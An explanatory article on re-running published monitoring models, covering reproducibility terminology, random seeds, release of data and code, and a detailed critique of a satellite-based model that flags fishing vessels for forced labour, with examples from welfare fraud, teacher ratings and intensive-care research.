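# Making a published monitoring model re-runnable: data, code, random numbers and documentation

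## What it means to re-run a model, and why it matters for monitoring

A monitoring model is a machine-learning model that scores many cases so that an authority can decide which to inspect. A program works out the scoring rules from past cases. Hospitals use monitoring models to pick out patients who may be developing sepsis, researchers use them to rank countries by the risk of mass killing, and Dutch cities have tried them on welfare claims. Re-running such a model means running its released code on its released data and checking whether this reproduces the reported results.

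Attempts to re-run a published model often fail. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reports that a number of systematic efforts to reproduce computational results failed in more than half of their attempts, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and workflow.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining it. The model used 315 variables about each recipient, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, on average about 1,000 people a year. Some had their bank statements checked, and others had home visits in which investigators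 reportedly counted the toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

A model's threshold is the cut-off above which it flags a case. Rotterdam's threshold was a position in a ranking. Amsterdam used a fixed score for a similar model, which it tried out in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. Under a fixed threshold, whether an application is flagged depends only on its own score. The difference matters when comparing two runs, because a person who moves up a ranking can push someone else off the list even if the other person's score has not changed.

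### Who needs to re-run it

The people most affected by a model usually have the least access to it. From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with a statistical model that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The model was not machine learning in the strict sense, but the problem is the same. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret, even from the district. Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

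The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) rejected most of the union's claims but let the one about fair procedure go ahead, because teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It relied on an older case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over a drug test. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court found that unfair. Re-running a model is the equivalent of retesting a sample, but it was harder to arrange here because each Houston score depended on everybody else's. The district had warned that correcting one teacher's data might change all the other teachers' reports. A teacher who wanted to check her own score therefore needed the data behind all of them.

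An authority that uses a model needs to be able to check that the model produced the list it acts on, and to produce the list again if somebody challenges it. Houston could not do this, and admitted that it neither verified nor audited what SAS sent. Amsterdam had its own code and data, but when it re-ran parts of its analysis while working with the journalists, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Some of the new figures also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports judged the results to be substantively the same, so the differences suggest a problem with the city's record-keeping more than with the bias report's findings.

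Outside researchers want to check a model's reported accuracy and then try things the authors did not try. Lighthouse Reports used a working copy of Rotterdam's model to score two versions of the same data, one with every recipient listed as a man and the other with every recipient listed as a woman. Women came out 1.25 times as likely to be on the high-risk list, which nobody could have learned from even a careful description of the model.

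### Re-run and replication

A re-run uses the original code and data, while a replication tests the same claim with new data, new code or both. For Rotterdam, a re-run would check whether the city's files produce the same scores for the same recipients. A replication might train a new model on another city's recipients and test whether it also finds fraud more often than random selection does.

A fully re-runnable model can still be wrong. As the National Academies point out, if the code contains a mistake, everyone who runs it will reproduce that mistake. In a footnote, the Houston judge distinguished whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own rules from whether the score measured good teaching.

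Other writers use these words differently, sometimes in the opposite sense. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes three camps. One treats "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms. Another uses "reproducibility" for running the original code on the original data and "replicability" for getting similar findings from new data. The third reverses these meanings. The paper also cites a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32 percent of respondents said they could tell the terms apart. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, swapped its two definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means roughly what a "reproduced" badge means now.

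Rewriting the code while keeping the old data is a borderline case. The National Academies reserve "replicability" for studies that each obtain their own data, while Desai and colleagues call a rewrite "independent reproducibility". It is safer to check what a team did than to rely on the label.

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) uses one word, "reproducibility", throughout and distinguishes three degrees of it by how much has to come out the same. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these degrees with two programs that read handwritten digits, one of which is supposed to be better.

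- **Outcome reproducibility:** every image gets the same label as in the original experiment.
- **Analysis reproducibility:** some labels differ, but the same calculation (here, the error rate) still shows the same program ahead.
- **Interpretation reproducibility:** the new team uses a different measure of performance and still reaches the original conclusion.

For a monitoring model, the outcome is each case's score and classification. The analysis is what researchers compute from these, such as the share of known offenders the model flags. The interpretation is the claim they base on the analysis, for instance that the model is good enough to guide inspections.

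Gundersen also sorts attempts by the material the new team has: R1 for a text description only, R2 for text and code, R3 for text and data, and R4 for all three. A re-run in which every case came out the same would be "OR4". The scheme is still in use, and *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a framework for computational reproducibility, builds on the three degrees. An earlier scheme of Gundersen's uses overlapping labels. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) adopts a version of it in which R1 means the same code on the same data, nearly the reverse of R1 here.

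A plain re-run seems to matter more for a monitoring model than for a scientific hypothesis. A monitoring model produces a list of particular people or ships, which can change even when the general conclusion holds, and anyone on the list has good reason to care whether a re-run gives the same list. Gundersen writes that when someone else runs the same program on the same hardware, only the person pushing the button has changed, and that this has "little if any value". Desai and colleagues agree that repetition adds hardly any trust unless the second team also checks that the code does what the paper describes. This seems right for a scientific hypothesis. However, an outsider rarely has the original hardware and software, and Gundersen accepts that running the code on a different computer with different supporting software does test the result to some extent.

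### Seeds and random forests

Two runs of the same code can differ because many learning algorithms are designed to use random numbers. One example is the random forest, the type of model that *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (Joo, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) used to flag fishing vessels.

A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees. Each tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions (was the vessel at sea for more than 200 days?), where each answer determines the next question or the final classification. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in its training data. Averaging many trees reduces this problem only if they differ, so the algorithm introduces randomness in two ways. It builds each tree from its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement, so some cases appear more than once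 and others not at all. When choosing each question, it considers only a random subset of the variables. In the simplest version, a case's score is the share of trees that classify it as positive.

The chance is not real chance. A computer calculates a sequence of pseudorandom numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence, hence the same samples and the same forest, as long as everything else stays the same. (It may not: Joo's notes to the fishing-vessel code warn that Macs handle seeds differently from Linux and Windows machines.)

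Changing the seed can change whether a model flags a case near the threshold. If a forest has 500 trees and a threshold of 0.56, and any one randomly grown tree has a 56 percent chance of classifying a case as positive, the number of positive trees varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.56 × 0.44), or about 11 trees. The score therefore typically moves by about 0.02 in either direction, and the model flags the case with about half of seeds. A case that scores around 0.9 would be flagged with virtually any seed. Growing 5,000 trees would reduce the typical movement to 0.007, which leaves fewer cases in doubt but doesn't settle the result for a case exactly at the threshold.

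Fixing the seed produces the same random numbers in every run, but those numbers are still arbitrary. This is why Gundersen and colleagues also want authors to report how much performance varies over several runs.

### What a re-run needs

The National Academies ask researchers to share their input data, their methods (ideally as code that runs), a description of the computing environment, and intermediate results for any step that nobody could repeat exactly. For a monitoring model, it helps to split this list into seven items, because losing each one makes a different claim impossible to support.

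| Item | What it is | What outsiders cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The records as the authors collected them | Whether the authors selected, matched and cleaned the cases properly |
| Processed data | The table that the model reads, one row per case | Whether the code, given the authors' own input, yields the reported scores |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data, train the model and compute the results | Whether the authors did what the paper describes |
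| Environment | The exact software versions and settings that the programs need | Whether a different result comes from the model or from the computer |
| Seeds | The starting numbers for every random step | Whether a different score is down to chance or to an error |
| Trained model | The finished model, saved as a file | What score the model in actual use gives to a particular case |
| Reported outputs | The score and classification of each case in the original run | Whether individual cases match, as opposed to totals |

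Some of these can replace others. Someone with the processed data, code, environment and seeds can often rebuild the trained model. Someone with the trained model can score cases without the training seeds, but scoring doesn't verify how the model was trained. Raw data are a poor substitute for processed data. The National Academies note that two researchers who run the same query on the same restricted database will get different datasets if they clean the records differently.

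Authors seem to overlook the reported outputs most easily when they share their work. Only 4 percent of AI studies share them, according to a survey that Gundersen and colleagues cite, and outcome reproducibility is impossible for the rest, however good the code. If a paper reports only "89 percent correct", an outsider has just one number to compare a re-run against.

Rotterdam's partial release of its model allowed some checks but not others. The city handed over its code, its own performance evaluations and eventually the trained model, but refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It sent charts of each variable instead, and accidentally included the real rows of data in the file behind the charts. The rows lacked labels showing who had broken the rules. So Lighthouse Reports could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it wrongly flagged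 women more often. That is a large gap in the evidence for an accusation of bias, and more computing could not have filled it without the labels.

### When two runs count as the same

An outsider may have everything needed to re-run a model and still get slightly different numbers. Whether the re-run has failed depends on which of three common standards is applied.

The strictest standard for a re-run is that every score matches the original to the last digit. The National Academies consider this a reasonable expectation for most computations. In some settings they allow an accepted range of variation, but only after someone has understood the numerical reasons for the differences. Exact matching is useful for diagnosis because even a harmless discrepancy in the ninth decimal place shows that something in the two set-ups differs.

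One standard for a re-run is that it **flags the same cases** as the original. Scores may change slightly as long as no case crosses the threshold, which is called a flip. This is the standard that matters to inspectors working from a list of flagged cases and to anyone who might be on that list.

A re-run may only need to reach **the same overall conclusion**, for example that the model finds most known offenders, even if the model classifies some individual cases differently. Computer-systems conferences use a similar standard. Under sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers award a "Results Reproduced" badge when their results agree with the paper's main claims "within the allowed tolerance", which is how much results can differ and still count as agreeing.

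If the threshold is unchanged, two runs that produce identical scores will flag the same people and so have the same number of hits and misses. But runs with the same counts can flag different people, and runs that flag the same people can have different scores. For example, two runs could each flag 1,000 people and be right about 600 of them, even though 30 people on the first list were replaced by 30 others on the second. Every published accuracy figure would match, although the two runs classified 60 people differently.

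The Houston district argued for the looser standard, telling the court that the Constitution does not require that teachers be able to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". The judge replied that the district worked with two decimal places and drew hard lines between its ratings, so an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. The teachers' expert had similarly observed that index values of −2.01 and −1.99 are not meaningfully different but fall into different categories. A tolerance of 0.02 would be more than adequate for most teachers in the district, but it would treat those two values as matching despite the change in category. A sensible tolerance therefore has to take account of how many cases lie near the threshold. It also has to be written down before the second run starts, because it is very easy to choose a tolerance that fits the results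 after seeing them.

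## A worked example: a model that flags fishing vessels for forced labour

Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing boats by satellite, helped build a model that flags vessels whose crews may be victims of forced labour. The International Labour Organization (ILO) defines forced labour as work that a person does involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. On fishing vessels it can involve debt, violence, withheld wages or confiscated passports. Few authorities look for it, and by late 2022 only 20 countries had ratified the ILO's Work in Fishing Convention (C188), which sets minimum working conditions on board.

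Many larger vessels broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and satellites pick up the signals. The model flags vessels that resemble those already reported for forced labour. Very long voyages, long fishing hours and few port visits might all be signs of forced labour.

### The first version and its critics

The first version appeared in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor* (McDonald, Costello and colleagues, 2021). The team found 193 vessels with documented cases of forced labour, but only 58 had transmitted enough AIS data to follow. In the end, 21 or 22 cases were left to train the model on (the paper gives both figures). The team then used the model to score 16,261 vessels for the years 2012 to 2018, and estimated that 14 to 26 percent were at high risk in at least one year. The estimate is a range because they ran the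 model under several assumptions, such as how many years before a report the abuse had begun. They called the work a proof of concept and stressed that they were not accusing any vessel of a crime.

In a letter to the same journal, *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a "proof of concept"*, Swartz, Cisneros-Montemayor and colleagues (2021) argued that the model was not even a proof of concept. They objected to the small dataset, the assumptions and the way the team had validated the model, and warned that the results could misinform policy.

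In *Reply to Swartz et al.*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues answered that they had spent more than a year looking for public reports of forced labour. They had also looked for a public list of vessels known to be free of it, and found none. They had validated the model by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. On average, it flagged 92 percent of the known positive cases, a measure called recall. They accepted that biased training data could lead to unjustified actions with serious consequences for people, and called for more validation.

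The reply doesn't really answer the objection about validation, because a model that flagged every ship would have a recall of 100 percent. Measuring how often a model flags innocent vessels requires testing it on vessels known to be innocent, and the team had none.

Joo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first version, conceded much of this in 2023. They listed faults including too few positive cases, no negative ones, and untuned forest settings. They also criticised the method of choosing the threshold, because it treated every unreported vessel as innocent, and noted that nobody had checked whether the model worked equally well across fishing gears and flags. They built the new model to try to fix these problems.

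### The data

Joo and colleagues collected 358 reported cases from news stories, government documents and campaign groups. They searched in 11 languages, pairing words such as "vessel" with phrases such as "buried at sea". They counted a case only if it pointed to at least one of the ILO's 11 indicators of forced labour and included either testimony from victims or witnesses, or an arrest, detention or prosecution.

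The team then searched for each vessel in the AIS tracking data. They tried its radio identity number first, then its IMO number (a permanent ship number), then its call sign and finally its name, unless many vessels shared that name. They could match only 72 of the 358 cases to AIS data for the right year.

Each of the 72 is a vessel-year, or one vessel in one calendar year. The team worked with whole years because reports seldom give exact dates and some crew members had moved between ships at sea. A vessel reported for abuse over several years therefore counts once for each year. There are 40 longliners (which trail long lines of baited hooks), 14 squid jiggers, 11 trawlers and 7 purse seiners (which close a net around a school of fish). Vessels with Asian flags account for 59 of the 72. The cases depend on where journalists and campaigners have looked, so they aren't a random sample of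 forced labour at sea.

Another 107,256 vessel-years, from 2012 to 2020, are unlabelled. Nobody has reported these vessels for forced labour, but nobody has cleared them either.

Finally, Joo and colleagues obtained a confidential list of 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified under C188. An inspection in port cannot guarantee decent conditions at sea, so the team used these vessels only to check the model's predictions, not to train it.

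The model can use 29 variables for each vessel-year, such as hours at sea, distance from port, gaps in AIS transmission, meetings with other vessels, engine power and type of gear. Many of these are estimates. One Global Fishing Watch algorithm estimates a vessel's type and size from its movements, and another estimates when it is fishing. In the data for the first version, McDonald and colleagues had a registered engine power for only 48 percent of vessel-years and used algorithmic estimates for the rest.

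### From data to scores

A program that learns to distinguish two groups normally trains on known examples of both. Here it has some known positive cases and many that could be either positive or negative, a problem called positive-unlabelled learning. Joo and colleagues treat the unlabelled cases as negative during training, although some are surely positive, and allow for that error when they set the threshold.

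1. Divide the positive and unlabelled cases into five groups. Train on four groups and score the fifth, then rotate until every group has had its turn. No forest ever scores a case that it was trained on.
2. From the four training groups, take all the positive cases and an equal number of unlabelled cases chosen at random. Do this ten times, to get ten balanced samples.
3. In each sample, discard variables that do not vary or that closely duplicate another (a correlation of 0.75 or more), and grow a random forest from the rest.
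4. Score the cases in the fifth group with all ten forests.
5. Repeat everything with three different seeds. Each case now has 30 scores, and their average is its final score.

All the vessels from one news story or report go into the same group. Two vessels in the same story may well have fished together and left similar tracks. If one were in the training data and the other in the test data, the model would recognise the second from the first, and its measured accuracy would be too high. This is a form of leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training.

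The balanced samples are very small. Four fifths of 72 is about 58, so each forest is trained on about 58 reported vessel-years and 58 of the roughly 86,000 unlabelled ones available. The whole procedure grows 150 forests (five groups, ten samples and three seeds), which together use at most about 8,600 unlabelled cases, or 8 percent of the total. The random numbers determine which cases are used, so anything that alters them changes the training data as well as how the forests grow. Averaging 30 scores reduces this effect but does not remove it.

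### Setting the threshold

Joo and colleagues estimated the largest share of positives among real vessels that the data would allow, and set the threshold for flagging a vessel to match. The common threshold of 0.5 makes little sense here, because the forests were trained on samples that were half positive and nobody knows the true share among real vessels.

The reasoning goes like this. Call the unknown share of positives among the unlabelled cases α. Write p(y) for how common a score y is among positive cases, n(y) for how common it is among negative cases and u(y) for how common it is among unlabelled cases. The unlabelled cases are a mixture of the other two kinds, so

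u(y) = α·p(y) + (1 − α)·n(y).

The last term cannot be negative, so α·p(y) cannot exceed u(y). Suppose half of the positive cases score above 0.8, but only 20 percent of the unlabelled cases do. Then at most 40 percent of the unlabelled cases can be positive, because half of those positives must be within that 20 percent. The true share could be much lower, since vessels without forced labour may behave just like vessels with it. The data can give an upper limit for α, written α*, but not α itself.

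To find the ceiling, Joo and colleagues adapted an algorithm by D. Ivanov. They fitted smooth curves to the scores of the positive and unlabelled cases and calculated the ratio p(y)/u(y) for each unlabelled case. Then they tried out different values of α in the formula

D(α) = α − the average of min(α·p(y)/u(y), 1) over the unlabelled cases.

The bracketed quantity is the probability that a case is positive, capped at 1. While α is below the ceiling, no case reaches the cap, so the average equals α and D is zero. Above the ceiling, some cases reach the cap and D starts to rise. With real data the bend is gradual, so the team took the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, which was 0.28. They set the threshold at the score that flags about 28 percent of cases.

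The model flags 28 percent of cases because its authors set it to, so the flags do not confirm the paper's headline figure that as much as 28 percent of vessels may operate using forced labour.

The 28 percent figure is also a ceiling only if the reported cases are typical of all forced labour at sea. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that these cases probably are not typical, and that correcting for this was beyond the scope of their work. If some kind of forced labour is never reported and leaves a different track, the true share could be higher. The calculation also leaves out vessels that do not broadcast AIS.

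Like Rotterdam's, the threshold depends on all the scores, so a re-run can change whether a vessel is flagged even if its own score stays the same.

### Results

The model flagged 29,734 of 107,381 vessel-years, a total that includes the reported and certified vessels. It flagged 64 of the 72 reported cases, a recall of 0.89. It left 52 of the 53 certified trawlers unflagged, so its specificity, the share of negative cases left unflagged, was 0.98.

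These are averages, and the results differ greatly between types of vessel. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published figures, shows how many reported cases someone would catch by flagging vessels of each type at random, at the same rate as the model does.

| Vessel type | Share of all vessel-years flagged | Reported cases | Reported cases flagged (recall) | Expected from random flagging |
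|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 79% | 40 | 40 (1.00) | 31.7 |
| Squid jiggers | 93% | 14 | 14 (1.00) | 13.0 |
| Purse seiners | 63% | 7 | 5 (0.71) | 4.4 |
| Trawlers | 6% | 11 | 5 (0.46) | 0.6 |
| All | 28% | 72 | 64 (0.89) | 49.7 |

Random flagging within each vessel type would catch about 50 of the 72 cases, a recall of 0.69, so a good part of the model's 0.89 recall comes from vessel type. The model flags nearly all squid jiggers, so we learn almost nothing from its perfect recall for them. Forced labour may be common enough among squid jiggers to justify flagging nearly all of them, but we can't determine that from recall.

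Trawlers are the odd case. Joo and colleagues present them as the model's weak spot, and it does miss more than half of the reported trawlers. They suggest that trawlers are too varied a group, with different nets, depths, sizes and target species, for the model to learn from 11 examples. Yet the model flags reported trawlers about eight times as often as trawlers in general, a far bigger improvement on chance than for any other type. With only 11 cases, neither observation is very secure. (Five out of 11 is 0.45, although the paper prints 0.46, perhaps because someone rounded twice. Anyone comparing a re-run with the paper should expect this mismatch.)

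The specificity of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 53 certified vessels were trawlers with non-Asian flags, and the model classifies 94 percent of all trawlers as negative. About 50 of the 53 would have come out negative by chance, and 52 did. None of the certified vessels were longliners or squid jiggers, which make up three quarters of all flagged vessel-years, so nobody knows how often the model wrongly flags them. Swartz and colleagues' objection about validation still applies to these vessels.

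Joo and colleagues also found that recall was 0.88 for vessels with Asian flags and 0.92 for the others, so the model does not seem to miss offenders from outside Asia. Testing whether it wrongly classifies Asian vessels as offenders more often would require certified Asian vessels.

### What the model is for

Joo and colleagues intend the model to guide port inspectors who cannot check every vessel and have no better information. They rule out using it as evidence in court or to predict future offences. They also say it cannot show whether a vessel's risk would fall if, for instance, the vessel spent less time at sea, because the model finds associations, not causes.

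These limits are part of their case for setting such a generous threshold. If a flag leads only to an inspection, they argue, overestimating forced labour does little harm. This seems reasonable for inspections, since an inspector who finds nothing wrong lets the ship go. But in Global Fishing Watch's *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, an undated interview, Joo hopes that seafood companies, unions and journalists will use the organisation's labour tools too. A seafood buyer who sees a flag may drop the supplier, and the owner might never learn why. Joo does say in the interview that a flag should prompt checks of contracts, insurance and crew shifts, since long fishing hours may be harmless if several crews take turns.

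In a port full of longliners, the model would flag about four vessels in five, so the flag alone is not much use to an inspector. The underlying scores would help more. The paper proposes sending inspectors mostly to high-scoring vessels but sometimes to low-scoring or doubtful ones, so that inspections also supply the negative cases the model lacks.

### What an outsider can re-run

Joo and colleagues wrote their code in R, a free programming language, and placed it with their training data on Zenodo, a public research archive. Macs handle random number seeds differently from Linux machines, so they give slightly different predictions. The paper gives the Linux results, and the code repository also has the Mac results.

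| Item | Released? | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, without vessels' identities or flag States | Train the model and check most of the published results |
| Model code | Yes | Run it on any computer with enough memory |
| Results from Linux and Mac | Yes | Compare a re-run with the results from the same kind of computer |
| The 53 certified trawlers | No, because of confidentiality agreements | Cannot check the specificity of 0.98 |
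| Flag States | No | Cannot calculate results for individual countries |
| Preprocessing queries | Code only | Can read them but not run them, because they need Global Fishing Watch's internal tables |
| Sensitivity and calibration analyses | Code only | Can read them but not run them, because they need withheld data |
| Analysis of port visits | Code only | Can read it but not run it, for the same reason |

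This release shares more than is usual for a monitoring model. Outsiders can retrain the whole model, which they could not do with Rotterdam's. Joo and colleagues say that specificity is the only figure in their results section that nobody else can reproduce. It is also the paper's only evidence about false alarms.

The missing pieces affect some of the other figures indirectly. The team chose the forest settings and the numbers of samples and seeds after testing which values gave accurate and stable predictions. They had only the 72 reported cases for measuring recall, so they probably used the same cases to choose the settings and to measure the final recall. That would make the recall of 0.89 slightly too high. An outsider can try other settings on the released data but cannot re-run the original tuning to see how much difference it made.

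A similar problem arises with one of the 29 variables, which counts a vessel's meetings at sea with vessels known to have used forced labour, so it partly depends on the labels the model is supposed to predict. A cautious outsider would want to rule out leakage by recalculating it for each split without the cases in the test group. This requires knowing which vessels met, which the anonymised table does not include.

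The first version's release went further in one respect, because McDonald and colleagues published their database of reported cases along with the training data. *emlab-ucsb/slavery-in-fisheries* (2020), the Zenodo record for that version, holds the code and data in a single 45-megabyte file, with a checksum so users can confirm their copy is identical.

### The model since 2023

The 2023 paper is a preprint and does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. In the interview, Joo says Global Fishing Watch is "continuously refining" the model and that the latest version correctly classifies more than 90 percent of both the reported and the certified vessels. The published recall was 89 percent, so the latest version must differ from the one on Zenodo, and the newer figure cannot be confirmed by re-running the released code. The organisation is also developing a second model that uses networks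 of meetings at sea to find ships that supply food and fuel to abusive vessels or take their catch. It hopes to add a page on labour conditions to Vessel Viewer, its public tool for looking up individual ships.

Global Fishing Watch released a related dataset in 2026. Its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* describes 11 indicators of illegal fishing, two of which measure a vessel's links to others reported for forced labour. The dataset does not include the forced-labour model's scores. According to the release notes, a vessel's figures may differ between the download and the public map because the download uses a newer algorithm to determine vessel types.

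The forced-labour model has the same weakness because its inputs include vessel type and many other estimates from Global Fishing Watch's data pipeline. On 21 October 2026 the organisation announced a new pipeline in *Version 5 Data Pipeline Release* (Global Fishing Watch, 2026). Even an insider who ran the preprocessing queries on the new pipeline's output would probably get somewhat different values for the same vessels in the same years. Starting from the table on Zenodo is a safer way to reproduce the 2023 predictions.

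## Releasing the data

The simplest way to let outsiders re-run a model is to publish its exact training table. Many data owners cannot do this because the rows describe patients, welfare recipients or fishing businesses. They can still use more limited arrangements, from removing names to letting a third party run the code on the owner's computers.

### Full public release

The Early Warning Project, a joint effort of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group. The project's model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability. It draws on more than 30 variables, including population, infant mortality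 and recent coup attempts, and on records of mass killings since 1960.

According to its report *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), the Early Warning Project puts its model and data on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and publishes a data dictionary that describes every variable. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014), a blog post about an early version of the model, had already reported that the data and code were on GitHub.

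An outsider can therefore retrain the model and compare the probabilities for all 168 countries with the published ones. They can also test the project's claim that about two in three countries with a new mass killing had ranked in the top 30. The human judgements behind the data are harder to check. The project compiles the list of mass killings itself and warns that its sources may not fully reflect conditions in places such as North Korea and Xinjiang, where governments restrict observers.

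Full openness limits the information the model can use. The project only uses variables that are public, regularly updated and available for nearly every country since at least 1960. It left out dangerous speech, which might be a useful predictor, because no suitable data exist. Most sources also publish their figures some months after the year ends. The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 came out in December 2024 using data for 2023, so they did not reflect the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that month.

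The Early Warning Project published its 2025–26 forecasts in December 2025. Its summary handout, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, lists the top 30 countries, headed by Burma, Chad and Sudan, and gives a source for every variable. Finding the matching data takes more care. In November 2025, eleven months after the 2024–25 release, the project's download page still offered the 2023–24 files. In January 2026 its *Reports & Downloads* page linked to the GitHub repository without giving a year. The handout also lists a variable for mass killings that began in 2023, where one would expect 2024. This may be left over from the previous handout, or the variable may be a year behind.

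Anyone re-running the forecasts should first check that they have the right files. One quick test is whether India ranks fourth with a risk of 7.5 percent, as The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported.

### Anonymised release

Joo and colleagues published the training table for the fishing-vessel model without the vessels' identities. For *Fishery catch records support machine learning-based prediction of illegal fishing*, Watson, Ames and colleagues (2023) disguised the numbers as well. They built their model to help investigators at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) find boats fishing where they had no permit.

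Off the US West Coast, some boats are allowed to fish only in state waters, within three nautical miles of shore. They do not have to carry a tracking device, but they must report their catch. Some species live mostly in deeper water, so the catch gives a good idea of where a boat has been. Two related models, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, were trained on records from trips with an observer on board. Both were correct on about 97 percent of the records held back for testing.

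The catch records are confidential, so Watson and colleagues published their code and a scaled version of the training and test tables. They replaced each numerical value x with

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values of that variable in the training data. A decision tree only asks whether a value is above or below a cut-off, so scaling makes practically no difference to it. An outsider can retrain both models and check the 97 percent.

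Outsiders can check the model's accuracy on past trips, but not how the team filtered the raw records or whether it correctly sorted trips into state and federal waters. NOAA's system applied the models to 57,401 records from trips without observers and flagged 564 of them, from 143 vessels. Investigators work from these flags, but outsiders cannot reproduce them because the raw records and the enforcement system are confidential.

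Anonymising a table can also make it harder to check for leakage between training and test data. The 9,225 observed trips produced 10,630 catch records, partly because some boats sold one catch to several buyers. Watson and colleagues split the data by record rather than by trip, so records from the same trip could end up in both the training and test sets. Redoing the split by trip requires knowing which records came from the same trip. The problem is probably small here, because the models did equally well when the team trained them on all years but one and tested them on the remaining year, which keeps nearly every trip's records together. Giving each trip an arbitrary number would let outsiders check this, but the more rows someone can link, the easier it is to recognise a boat.

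The main risk of this kind of release is that someone could recognise the vessels. Fishing vessels broadcast their positions, so a person with the tracking data could calculate each vessel's hours at sea and look for the matching row in Joo and colleagues' table. Scaling the weights also gives weak protection. Watson and colleagues entered zero for any species that a boat did not land, so each scaled weight is the real weight divided by the column's maximum. A fish buyer who recognised one of its own purchases could work out the maximum, and from that every other weight in the column.

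### Access by application

Some owners let researchers apply for the data. A well-known medical example is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database of patients at a Boston hospital. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 50,000 admissions. Applicants must complete a course on research ethics and sign a data use agreement. They then have access to the same raw records that were used in any paper based on MIMIC-III.

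This has often not been enough. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, collected 28 papers that used MIMIC to predict which patients would die. They tried to rebuild the patient samples for the papers' 38 experiments from the published descriptions. They report that half of the samples differed in size from the original by at least 25 percent, although the figures in their tables give 17 of 38. The largest gap was 11,767 patients, between the 10,202 that one paper reported and the 21,969 that Johnson and colleagues found.

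The figure of 17 out of 38 probably makes the papers look better than they are. Seven samples matched exactly, but four used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients and three were random samples of a fixed size, which the team could match by drawing the same number. Of the other 31, 17 (more than half) were off by more than 25 percent. Johnson and colleagues had also dropped two studies whose selection rules were too complex to attempt. On the other hand, they deliberately did not contact the original authors, who could have explained some of the differences. They also used MIMIC-III for papers based on MIMIC-II, and the two versions define an intensive-care stay slightly differently.

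A reconstructed sample can match the original in size and still contain different patients. Johnson and colleagues describe one sample as among the most faithfully reproduced (10,696 patients against 10,066), because a PhD thesis had set out the selection rules in full. Yet their tables give a death rate of 17 percent for the original and 6.35 percent for the reconstruction. The two teams may have counted deaths differently, but comparing sample sizes alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

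Most of the trouble came from rules that the authors left out or worded loosely. Papers did not give the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counted as an adult, or how people admitted twice were handled. "Medical ICU patients" could mean patients in a particular ward or under a particular team of doctors. Several studies of deaths within a year of leaving hospital seem to have excluded patients who died in hospital without saying so, perhaps because the authors thought it was obvious. Only 3 of the 28 papers had open code.

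Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *ACES* (2024) cites it as showing that more than half the time nobody could reliably reconstruct the patient samples, a stronger claim than Johnson and colleagues made. But later reviews support the general point. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) examined 22 studies and found only two with both public data and public code, one of them by Moor's own team. Five of the studies used only MIMIC-III, yet the share of patients with sepsis in their samples ranged from 7.7 to 63.6 percent. These five studies defined sepsis differently, and some studies in the review had removed some of the patients without it.

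*Machine Learning Models in Sepsis Outcome Prediction for ICU Patients*, a review from December 2024, found that only 2 of 19 studies had shared their code or processed data. Those that used MIMIC called it publicly available but did not share the subset they had analysed. A list of MIMIC admission numbers would have let anyone else with access to the database select the same patients. Code sharing may be improving. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (2026) found that 34 of 86 studies had public code, although these studies combined several types of data and are not directly comparable with those in the sepsis review.

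### Synthetic data

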